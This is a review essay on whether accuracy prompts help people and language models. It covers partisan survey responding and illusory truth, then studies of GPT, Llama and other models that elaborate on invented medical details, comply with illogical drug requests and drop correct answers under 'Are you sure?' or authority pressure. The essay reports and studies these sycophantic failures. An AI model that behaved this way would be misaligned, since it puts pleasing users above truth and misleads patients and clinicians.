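With a drift rate of v = 0.5 and boundaries at a distance of b = 1, a person makes the better decision 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. Doubling either number raises the success rate to 88%, but doubling the boundary distance increases the average time to 3.05 units, while doubling the drift rate reduces it to 0.76.

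Lin and colleagues found that the prompts made people focus more on accuracy when deliberating, but did not make them deliberate more. This counts against the idea that the prompts work by making people think for longer, and supports the idea that they lead people to use what they already know when deciding.

The result is less useful for distinguishing attention from motivation. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023) describes six experiments with 951 people in which social rewards and punishments, similar to likes and dislikes, depended on whether posts were true. Participants became more discerning, and in a drift-diffusion analysis they again gave more weight to the relevant evidence. These experiments changed what people stood to gain from sharing accurately, so a similar pattern can appear whether people are reminded of a goal they already had or given a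 new reason to pursue it.

### Better sharing without better judgement

In the limited-attention model, a prompt makes people more likely to consider how false a headline seems, without changing how false it seems to them. Sharing can therefore improve while people's judgement of the news stays the same. Asking people directly whether a headline is accurate already makes them think about accuracy, so an earlier reminder should add little.

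Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of prompts on accuracy judgements in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024). They ran five experiments using psychological inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. The inoculation was a video about emotional language, which is common in misinformation. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video helped people notice emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true content from false. An accuracy prompt alone did not improve their judgement, but people who received a prompt before the video became better at telling true headlines from false ones.

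The model predicts that the prompt alone would fail, but the success of the combination is harder to explain. If the accuracy question already makes people think about accuracy, they should have applied the video's lesson without a prompt. The researchers suggest that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. The order may also have mattered. People who were already thinking about accuracy could have learned from the video that emotional language is a warning sign of falsehood, not just a matter of style. In that case, the prompt helped them learn something new as well as use what they already knew.

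How false a headline seems depends partly on what the reader is doing, which the model also leaves out. In *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) asked 3,157 Americans to judge political and COVID-19 news. People were worse at telling true from false when they were also asked about sharing the news. Epstein told MIT News that each question acts as a prompt, so asking about sharing and accuracy together can undermine people's judgement. Thinking about an audience may therefore distract people even while they are trying to judge the truth.

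This also affects the estimate that confusion explains 33.1% of false sharing. Participants in that experiment judged each headline just before deciding whether to share it, so the sharing question may have caused some of their mistakes. Some people who seemed not to know whether a headline was true may have failed to use what they knew. In *Social media*, a commentary on the study by Epstein and colleagues, Reyna (2023) similarly argues that focusing on accuracy helps people recognise what they already know.

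### When repetition overrides knowledge

People can fail to use their knowledge even when nobody mentions sharing. Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and repeated the test two and four weeks later with a mix of old and new statements. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, people rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true. Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that this illusory truth effect occurs even when people know the information is wrong.

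The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and ratings of truth rose with the number of repetitions. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the effect even among people whose own position contradicted the claims.

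Repetition can also weaken an accuracy prompt. Suppose the false headline in the earlier example becomes so familiar that F falls from 1 to 0.5. A reader who considers accuracy and politics now gets −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and shares the headline. The prompt has directed the reader's attention to accuracy, but the headline no longer seems false enough to stop them from sharing it.

Judging a claim's accuracy when it first appears offers some protection against the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe claims more when they are repeated. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) found that this early judgment weakened the effect of repetition on how accurate news headlines seemed. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no illusory truth effect when people focused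 on accuracy, whether they had seen many advertisements or few.

Judging a claim early may lead people to check it against what they know, so that they remember their doubts when they see it again. They may also remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would reduce the effect of repetition without any new use of knowledge. Either way, the protection comes from assessing the claims themselves, and the standard accuracy prompt asks people to assess only one unrelated headline. It may therefore offer much less protection against claims that they see repeatedly.

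## Do people say what they believe when asked or paid to be accurate?

Small payments for correct answers make Democrats and Republicans disagree less about political facts. The gap between their answers typically shrinks by about a third, and in the two best-known sets of experiments it shrank by about half or more. But people who change an answer for money may not have believed the new answer all along. On the most heated political rumours, asking people to be honest has barely changed what they say.

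### Expressive responding

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that supports one's own side instead of the answer one believes. In January 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's was plainly larger, but according to Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. It is hard to see how so many Trump voters could have believed that answer.

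Most factual questions don't come with a photograph that shows the answer, so a wrong answer can have several explanations. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under Obama, when it fell, may know the truth and say the opposite, which political scientists call cheerleading. They may be unsure and think only of things that make Obama look bad, which is known as congenial inference. Or they may sincerely reason that Democrats manage the economy badly, so unemployment probably rose. This reasoning leads to the same answer, but as an honest guess rather than expressive responding.

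Paying people to be accurate could reveal what they already believed if they had been cheerleading, that is, giving answers that favored their side instead of the ones they believed. But if they had searched their memory in a one-sided way, payment could make them search it more fairly, which is closer to doing extra work. The difference matters for accuracy prompts too, because the limited-attention account assumes that people already have a view of what is true when they decide what to share.

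### Paying for correct answers

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, began with a simple model of how people choose between an answer that flatters their party and one that doesn't:

Value of an answer = (1 + I) × p + c × e

Here p is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be correct, I is the payment for a correct answer, and the 1 represents the satisfaction of answering truthfully. The variable c is the pleasure of supporting one's party, and e is 1 for the party's answer and 0 for the other.

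Suppose that c is 0.3, that a correct answer pays 1, and that "don't know" is worth 1.25 when the researchers pay for it. The table compares someone who thinks their party's answer has a 36% chance of being correct with someone who puts it at 45%:

| Chance that the party's answer is correct | Payment | Party's answer | Other answer | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | None | 0.66 | 0.64 | Not offered |
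| 36% | For correct answers and "don't know" | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 45% | None | 0.75 | 0.55 | Not offered |
| 45% | For correct answers and "don't know" | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Without payment, both people give their party's answer, although both think it is probably wrong. Payment leads the person at 36% to switch to the other answer. The person at 45% keeps the party's answer if the researchers pay only for correct answers, because switching hardly improves the chance of earning anything. This person gives it up only if the researchers also pay for "don't know". A partisan gap that remains after payment therefore doesn't prove that people sincerely disagree.

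Bullock and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding correct answers in October 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans in a national internet survey. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question, on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. In the treatment group, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, an incentive the researchers valued at about 17 cents per answer. On the eight questions that divided the parties, the average gap between them was 11.8% of the response scale without the incentive and 5.3% with it, a reduction of 55%.

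In 2012, they ran a second experiment with 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk and offered some of them between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. The partisan gap was 14.5% of the scale in the control group and 5.8% in the group paid only for correct answers, a 60% reduction. Another group could also earn a smaller amount by choosing "don't know", and its gap was 2.8%, or 80% below the control group's. This group chose "don't know" 48% of the time, even though a correct answer paid three to five times as much.

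The 80% figure is good evidence that many people knew they didn't know the answers, but weaker evidence that they had been insincere. The researchers scored "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, which narrows the gap automatically. If the people who chose it were otherwise as partisan as everyone else, this scoring alone would have reduced the gap from 5.8% to about 3.0%, almost exactly what happened. Malka and Adelman also point out that the control group had no "don't know" option, so some of its partisan answers may have been sincere guesses.

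### Less bias without more correct answers

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's party minus the percentage that were wrong against it. Across both surveys, paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

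The 2008 survey also tested a cue that cost nothing. One group read a message explaining that the researchers wanted to know whether economic statistics were reaching the public, and that it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. It reduced bias as much as the payment did:

| 2008 survey | Wrong, suits own party | Correct | Wrong, suits other party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
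| Control | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Accuracy message | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The message made people's answers less partisan but hardly any more accurate. Errors that favored their own party fell, and errors in the other direction rose by almost as much. If people had mainly been hiding correct answers, the share of correct answers should have risen. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people overcorrected. In signal detection terms, the pattern looks more like a shift in the criterion than an improvement in discrimination.

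Payment worked somewhat better, raising the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across the two surveys. But Malka and Adelman note that payment did not increase accuracy in Bullock and colleagues' supplementary analyses, and that an accuracy message in the 2008 experiment did not reduce the partisan gap.

*Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes a similar pattern when people sort statements into facts and opinions. Partisans tend to call an opinion a fact if they agree with it. They do this less if they can first say whether they agree, but, as the title suggests, they were no better at the task.

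Prior and colleagues also found some evidence that the cues brought out existing knowledge. The payment and the message made no difference to people who had scored poorly on a separate test of political knowledge, but both reduced bias among well-informed people, who were the most biased in the control group. This pattern fits that explanation, but the cues could instead have made people think harder, since well-informed people are also better at working out an answer.

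### Rumours and election fraud

Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, looked for insincerity in two well-known false rumours, that Obama is a Muslim and that the Bush administration was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. He tried several ways of getting Republicans to be honest about the first and Democrats about the second. The table shows how many people endorsed each rumour in ordinary questioning and under each method, using figures from Malka and Adelman:

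| Method | Republicans on Obama | Democrats on 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people to set aside their feelings about politicians | 32% → 34% | 22% → 19% |
| Warning that some people pretend to believe such claims | 34% → 34% | 21% → 20% |
| Letting people who reject the rumour skip five minutes of questions | 44% → 42% | 36% → 27% |
| Counting beliefs anonymously | 44% → 37% | Not tested |

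Insincerity seems to explain only part of the nine-point fall among Democrats. When Berinsky reversed the offer, so that people could skip the questions by accepting the rumour, endorsement rose from 36% to 41%. Some participants were evidently giving whatever answer let them finish sooner. After allowing for them, Berinsky estimated that only 3.5% of Democrats had been insincere, and the same calculation gave an estimate of zero for Republicans.

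The anonymous count is known as a list experiment. Some participants saw four statements and reported only how many they agreed with, while others saw the same four plus the rumour that Obama is a Muslim. Republicans agreed with an average of 2.02 statements without the rumour and 2.40 with it, which implies that about 37% believed it, seven points fewer than the 44% who endorsed it openly. But the same comparison implied that 8% of Democrats were pretending to believe the rumour, and they had little partisan reason to do so. The seven-point difference among Republicans may therefore come from the method.

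Graham and Yair (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. None of their five interventions, which included requests for honesty and a list experiment, had a statistically significant effect. No estimate among Republicans was larger than two percentage points, and three of the five were in the wrong direction. Fahey's *Expressive Responding and Partisan Misperceptions* found that such treatments can backfire for false beliefs about elections and public health, and concluded that people genuinely hold these beliefs.

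These null results also have a weakness, because a request may not be enough to stop people cheering for their side. Across 44 American studies, treatments of all kinds reduced the partisan gap from about 19% of the response scale to 14%. Payment reduced it by about six points, and requests or pledges by about two. But researchers have mostly used the two methods on different subjects, so the difference doesn't show that payment is three times as effective.

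The effect of paying for accuracy seems to depend on the subject. Most people have no firm view on the cost of servicing the national debt, but many have heard for years that an election was stolen. Peterson and Iyengar paid for correct answers on more divisive topics, such as climate change and illegal voting, and the gap fell from 32% of the scale to 22%. When they asked about COVID-19 in July 2020, payments of up to a dollar had no significant effect on it.

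### Guessing what the researcher will mark correct

Malka and Adelman argue that some people who are paid for correct answers may give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct rather than the one they believe. For example, a Republican who believes that officials covered up election fraud can still guess that a university researcher will mark "no fraud" as correct. The risk is smaller for questions with an agreed source, such as the official unemployment rate. It is also smaller if half of the correct answers favour each party, because always choosing the answer that favours Democrats would then earn the payment only half the time.

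One solution is to pay people for correct predictions, which Graham and Yair call betting on the future. Participants cannot look up the answers, which depend on later events. In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues used this method when they asked 2,000 Americans to predict that month's COVID-19 cases and Trump's approval rating for handling the pandemic. Paying for accuracy did not narrow the partisan gap in predictions of cases, but it roughly halved the gap in predictions of Trump's approval. The same people may have believed their predictions about cases but used their predictions about approval to express support for or opposition to Trump.

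Graham later used this design to study economic expectations after Trump's return to power. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that people who could earn money for accurate forecasts showed no sign of having exaggerated their views.

### Pleasing one's own side

Payment has also changed how people judge news. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged the accuracy of true and false political headlines, and some could earn up to a dollar for judging correctly. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the opposing party, an increase that general caution can't explain.

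In the third experiment, payment again reduced partisan bias more clearly than it improved accuracy. The reduction in bias was significant. Accuracy discernment rose from 2.30 to 2.76 when headlines showed their source and from 2.00 to 2.15 when they did not, but neither increase was significant on its own.

Another condition rewarded people for identifying headlines that members of their own party would like, which made their accuracy judgements worse. Thinking about what allies would like may have distorted people's beliefs, or only made them more willing to give a partisan answer. Either way, incentives can reduce accuracy as well as improve it, so a paid answer is not automatically more sincere than an unpaid one.

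### Telling participants the hypothesis

Participants might also change their answers to help the researcher, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. In 2019, Mummolo and Peterson tested this by repeating five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants and telling a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected to find. This information did not change the results, and even offering participants money to behave as expected did not consistently change them.

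This finding makes it less likely that accuracy prompts work because participants want to please the researchers. Participants usually see only one version of a survey, so even those who want to help may not know how to produce the difference the researchers expect. But the finding is weaker evidence against this explanation when researchers explicitly ask for accuracy, which makes the desired behaviour obvious, or pay for correct answers, since participants can then earn money by guessing the researchers' view.

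### Working out what people believed before

Suppose someone says unemployment is 9% in an ordinary survey but 6% when a correct answer earns a dollar. They may have known the lower figure, worked it out after thinking harder, or guessed what the researcher would accept. All three would produce the same new answer, so it can't show what the person believed before. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that partisan answers often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their causes are difficult to determine.

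The best evidence comes from cases where researchers can tell what a person knows without asking. Shino, Smith and Uribe compared Florida voters' answers with official records and found that many Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed to vote in person, though some may have misremembered. Such records are rare, and a separate knowledge test, like the one in Prior and colleagues' surveys, is a rougher substitute. With language models, researchers can sometimes confirm beforehand that the model has the correct information.

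Researchers can check whether payment makes people think differently by announcing it only after participants have read the question and begun to form an answer. Khanna and Sood used this approach, but it works only for the first question, because people then expect to earn money on the rest. Peterson and Iyengar instead let participants choose a news source to consult before answering. Payment did not make participants less likely to choose sources that favoured their own party, which counts against the idea that it made them search for information more fairly. Paid participants could still have searched their own memories more fairly.

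Researchers can also make simpler improvements, such as counting correct answers separately from partisan ones, offering "don't know" to the control group as well, and reversing the incentive, as Berinsky did, to find out who will give whichever answer is rewarded.

Asking people how confident they are is of limited help in telling whether they believe their answers. Malka and Adelman point out that an unsure person may be guessing honestly or taking the chance to support their party, and that someone who claims to be certain may be certain or may be exaggerating to support their party.

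## Do models answer more truthfully when told to attend to accuracy?

Models sometimes answer more truthfully when told to attend to accuracy, but the effect depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Warning models that a medical case might contain false information, or telling them they may refuse illogical requests, has cut their errors by between a third and more than nine-tenths. General requests for accuracy have worked less well, and in one large test of science summaries they made errors more common. Telling older models to check an answer they had already given often made the answer worse. None of these experiments tested models in situations where they had a reason to lie.

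### The human experiment on GPT models

In *The Intervention Effect of Accuracy Prompt on Misinformation Sharing*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated the human experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They compared each model's willingness to share true and false items with and without an accuracy prompt.

Their first study used headlines from earlier experiments on people. The prompt made both models less willing to share false headlines and more willing to share true ones, and sharing discernment improved more in GPT-4o. Discernment also improved in the second study, which used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The third study used news published after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised it. GPT-4o still improved significantly, but GPT-3.5 improved only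 a little.

Accuracy prompts hardly change people's willingness to share true headlines, but they increase sharing of true headlines by models, so greater caution can't fully explain the models' response.

Asking a language model what it would share is odd, though, because GPT-4o has no followers or account and can only answer as some kind of person would. Without an accuracy prompt, it may answer as an ordinary social media user who shares whatever is striking. A reminder about accuracy suggests someone more careful. The model may recognise false headlines equally well in both roles, but act on that knowledge only in the careful one. Sharing discernment would then rise because the model had changed roles, although it still needs to know which headlines are false to play the careful role.

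GPT-4 predicted the results of a behavioural science study about as well as 119 human experts. Its forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The best-known accuracy-prompt experiments also appeared before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have learned how participants are supposed to react. This could explain why the newer model showed the larger effect.

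TruthfulQA has a different weakness, because its false answers are mostly popular myths and a model can score well just by rejecting any answer that sounds like one.

The study of recent news is the most interesting of the three because the models could not have memorized fact-checks of those stories. Jiang and colleagues take its result as evidence that the prompt triggered deeper analysis in GPT-4o. The model may have identified some stories as implausible, but it may also have relied on style, since false news often uses more emotional language. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one fact in a true story while keeping its style. If the prompt still improved discernment, style could not explain the improvement.

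Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the prompts shifted the models' "internal attentional focus" towards accuracy. They inferred this from the answers. They could not have looked for the shift directly, because OpenAI doesn't give outside researchers access to these models' activations. In their Chinese abstract, they write only that the prompts may shift the models' attention.

In language models, "attention" also refers to the calculation that lets each layer draw on earlier tokens. Adding text on any subject changes this calculation. To show that an accuracy prompt has a special effect on it, researchers would need an open model and a control prompt of the same length on another subject.

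Researchers measured how long people took to respond. The closest equivalent for a model is how much text it writes before answering. If an accuracy prompt improves a model's answers even when the model can reply only with a rating, the prompt must have changed what the model computes before it writes anything.

For someone using a chatbot, the truth of the answers matters, not willingness to share. Accuracy prompts improve what people choose to share, but not how well they judge whether it is true.

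### Invented details in medical cases

Medicine offers a more practical test, because a doctor's notes can contain mistakes that a chatbot should catch. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

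They then repeated the test with a short caution. According to HealthDay, it warned the models that the information might be inaccurate, and told them to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5, again with a single mitigation prompt:

| | Errors without the prompt | Errors with the prompt |
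|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

These effects are large, but the caution goes well beyond directing attention to accuracy, since it also specifies what may be wrong and how the model should respond. The human equivalent would be warning participants that some headlines are fake and telling them to say so when they have doubts.

GPT-5 made more errors than GPT-4o by default but far fewer with the prompt. It could evidently avoid most of these errors without any new medical information, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason for its poor default score. Perhaps it detected the invented details but answered as if they were real because it treated the doctor's notes as given. It may also have been more thorough than GPT-4o in following the instruction to express uncertainty.

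The scoring can't show whether models got better at telling real details from false ones or only became more cautious (in signal detection terms, whether discrimination improved or only the criterion moved). According to Medical Economics (2025), a response counted as a success if it expressed uncertainty or left the false detail out. A model that hedged about every blood test would therefore do very well. Every case contained an invented detail, so the error rate doesn't measure how often the caution makes models doubt something real.

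A better test would include a real but obscure detail in some of the cases, such as the blood test for neuron-specific enolase, which some cancers release. If the caution made models reject "serum neurostatin" but accept neuron-specific enolase, it would have helped them distinguish real details from invented ones.

Unnecessary doubts matter because most medical notes are accurate. If one case in a hundred contains a false detail, and the warning leads a model to challenge 5% of the other 99, the model will raise about five false alarms for every real mistake in the notes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the experiment as unlike real-world use because the researchers misled the models on purpose. Real notes are more likely to contain a misspelt drug or a result from the wrong patient, and a warning that works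 on made-up details may not help much with those errors.

Omar and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, but this brought no significant improvement. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the errors were not mainly due to chance. The models' most probable response was to elaborate on the invented detail, and the caution made a different response more probable.

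### Requests that rest on a false premise

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used brand and generic names like these to write requests that make no sense. In one, they told the model that Tylenol had new side effects and asked it for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. The models could match the brand names to the drugs when the researchers asked directly, so they knew enough to object.

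Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that three GPT models complied with all 50 illogical requests. Even the most resistant model, one of Meta's Llama models, complied with 42%. The researchers then told the models that they could reject a request, asked them to recall the relevant medical facts first, or did both. Doing both worked best, and the GPT models then rejected the requests and gave the correct reason 94% of the time.

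This is good evidence that an instruction can bring out latent knowledge, because the researchers had separately confirmed that the models had the knowledge. Requiring the correct reason also makes it harder for a model to succeed through caution alone. One Llama model sometimes refused without a proper explanation, which could have been just caution.

Asking for the facts first also makes the model write that Tylenol is acetaminophen, which it can then use when it responds to the request. Permission to refuse supplies no such fact, so a gain from permission alone would be better evidence that the model already had the necessary knowledge but had been prioritizing compliance with the request.

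Models show the same gap with neuromyths, popular false beliefs about the brain. They recognised individual myths better than people did, but usually failed to challenge a myth when a user's question assumed it was true. They did clearly better when researchers explicitly asked them to correct mistakes. A cue to look for errors can therefore help even when the model would recognise the myth if asked about it directly.

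### A request for accuracy that backfired

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied mistakes that are easier to miss. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether each summary claimed more than the original. For example, if a paper reports that a treatment reduced pain in a group of patients, a summary might say that the treatment reduces pain. That wording extends the result to everyone, even though it contains no invented fact.

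Even when asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of their summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary.

It isn't clear why the request for accuracy made the summary less accurate. It may have changed the summary's style. A definite statement sounds more authoritative than one that mentions a particular group of patients, so a model imitating an expert may drop the qualification.

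The result also suggests why the medical instructions did better. "Avoid inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as inaccurate, and a missing qualification may not count. An instruction to keep the past tense and state who took part would name the problem, much as the medical caution did. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a lower temperature, although that made no significant difference to the invented medical details.

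### How much does any change of wording matter?

Asking people how funny a headline is, instead of how accurate, had no effect on what they would share. Researchers can't assume that language models will also be unaffected by irrelevant wording. If a model's accuracy rises by three points after a cue, researchers need to know how much it would have changed after an unrelated sentence.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how little a model's answers vary when the same prompt is run again, from perturbation stability, which is how little they vary when someone changes details of the prompt that should make no difference.

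Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% when it has to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. If it always failed the same 5%, it would score 95% on both measures. The gap would mean that the model sometimes gets a question wrong that it can answer on another try or in a slightly different form. A cue could then help it answer such questions more reliably. But a researcher who tried the cue only once could mistake chance variation for an effect.

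Tone is a useful comparison for accuracy cues because it adds no information to the question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite, 82.2% when they were neutral and 84.8% when they were very rude. This four-point range amounts to two questions out of 50. The difference between the extremes was statistically significant over ten runs of each tone, but repeating the same 50 questions can't show whether the result holds for other questions.

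One rude prompt also told the model to try to focus, and another told it to figure the question out. These sound more like requests for effort than the polite prompts do, and that difference could account for some of the gain.

In an earlier experiment, described by Dobariya and Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with prompts at eight levels of politeness and found no consistent benefit from rudeness. Accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 79.1% with no clear trend, and was 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest.

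Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found even smaller effects from emotional language in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*. They added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. The best result came from encouragement written by people, which raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, while anger lowered it by about 0.1%. The researchers did no significance tests. Baseline accuracy, without emotional language, ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, a wider range than any emotion produced.

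Patel and colleagues also report that positive emotional language made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or please the user, but their evidence is mixed. They had GPT-4o mini compare its responses with and without this language and pick the more positive one. A score of 0.5 meant no difference. Encouragement written by the model scored between 0.61 and 0.73, but encouragement written by people scored between 0.39 and 0.53. A positive response can also be accurate, since some poems deserve praise.

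The most careful wording experiment here changes a single word. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of each of 900 questions about science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their seven models:

| Added word | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 59.1% | 24.4% |
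| Polite, such as "please" | 63.3% | 59.9% | 19.9% |
| Random, such as "banana" | 60.3% | 45.9% | 15.7% |
| Strong swear word | 62.0% | 46.9% | 15.6% |

Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise the harm from toxic language, but random words did about as much damage, lowering the scores of GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly more than swear words did. Much of the harm therefore probably comes from adding a word that doesn't belong. Politeness lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 1.4 points and raised Gemini's by 0.9, but only the fall was statistically significant.

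The researchers limited the models' answers to one token. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Dobariya and Kumar also limited answers to a single letter. Without room to reason in writing, a model can't recover from a distraction, so these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of tone in normal use.

They still give a rough basis for comparison. An ordinary change of tone can raise or lower a short-answer score by several points, so a gain of two or three points from an accuracy cue does not show that the mention of accuracy caused it. The 30-point fall in GPT-4o's medical errors and the 94% rejection rate for illogical drug requests are much too large for a change of tone to explain.

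### Asking a model to check its answer

Users can also ask for accuracy after the model has answered, by telling it to check its work. This can help only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. If p is the proportion of answers that were right to begin with, r the proportion of wrong answers that the model corrects and w the proportion of right answers that it abandons, then:

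Change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × w

Suppose a model starts with 80% of its answers right, then corrects 30% of its mistakes and abandons 10% of its correct answers. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 78%, even though the model was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. It would have to be four times as likely to keep its accuracy at 80%, and about 32 times as likely to maintain a starting accuracy of 97%.

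Early models could not improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then improve it, with no outside information. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

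The wording of the request probably contributed, because a model told to find problems may report some even when none exist. Huang and colleagues also explain why some earlier experiments reported success. Researchers had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had the chance to change a correct answer. This made w zero in the formula, so accuracy could not fall.

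These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, and this reasoning often includes checking a first attempt. But as models improve, a further check has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones, so even a good checker can lower accuracy.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" adds social pressure to a request for accuracy. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models this way on seven tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Users who ask this question often suspect a mistake, so a model may treat it as evidence of one. That inference would be reasonable if users questioned only wrong answers, but the researchers also questioned correct ones.

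The same thing can happen before the model has answered. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, asked five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions as a student might. In some versions, the student asked about one option ("Is it C?"), and in others the student hesitated between two.

Questions like this moved the models towards whatever the student mentioned. Accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the correct answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong answers. Both extremes came from the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano. If the questions had led the models to check the option more carefully, accuracy should have improved whether the option was right or wrong.

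The effect on a single question can be large. In one case, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked about C instead, the probability of B fell to 1% and that of C rose to 98.9%. The suggestion contained no information about the subject, and the model had favoured B without it.

Larger models were less affected by a student's suggestion. GPT-4o switched to an answer that the student had mentioned on 4.4% of questions, compared with 18.8% for GPT-4.1-nano. However, GPT-4.1 switched on 6.2%, although it was newer than GPT-4o and about equally accurate without suggestions. Arvin also found that the models were hardest to sway when they initially gave an option a very high or very low probability. Suggestions therefore have the most influence when the model is unsure, which is also when a user has the most reason to ask for a check.

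Confident users influence models' answers even more. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which users assert wrong answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine did so more than 95% of the time, although part of that figure reflects a failure to follow instructions. Claiming to be a senior doctor was the most effective way to change a model's answer.

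Researchers can remove most of this pressure by giving the answer to a fresh copy of the model without indicating who wrote it or whether anyone doubts it. If they include both right and wrong answers, they can measure r and w separately and see whether the check helps the model tell them apart or only makes it more likely to object.

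## Does an instruction to judge truth change a model's internal states?

Asking a model whether a statement is correct, and prompting it for an answer, changes its activations and the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. This is limited evidence that the model has become more truthful, because the correct answer is usually also the expected one, and a probe may be detecting either. Adding an honesty cue to a question that already asks for a judgement makes little difference. Telling a model to lie clearly changes its activations and usually changes its answers.

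### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of statements that they have labelled true or false. For each statement they record h, the list of activations at one layer and one token, usually the last token because the model has processed the whole statement by then. They then subtract μ, the average of h across the training statements, to get how each statement's activations differ from the average.

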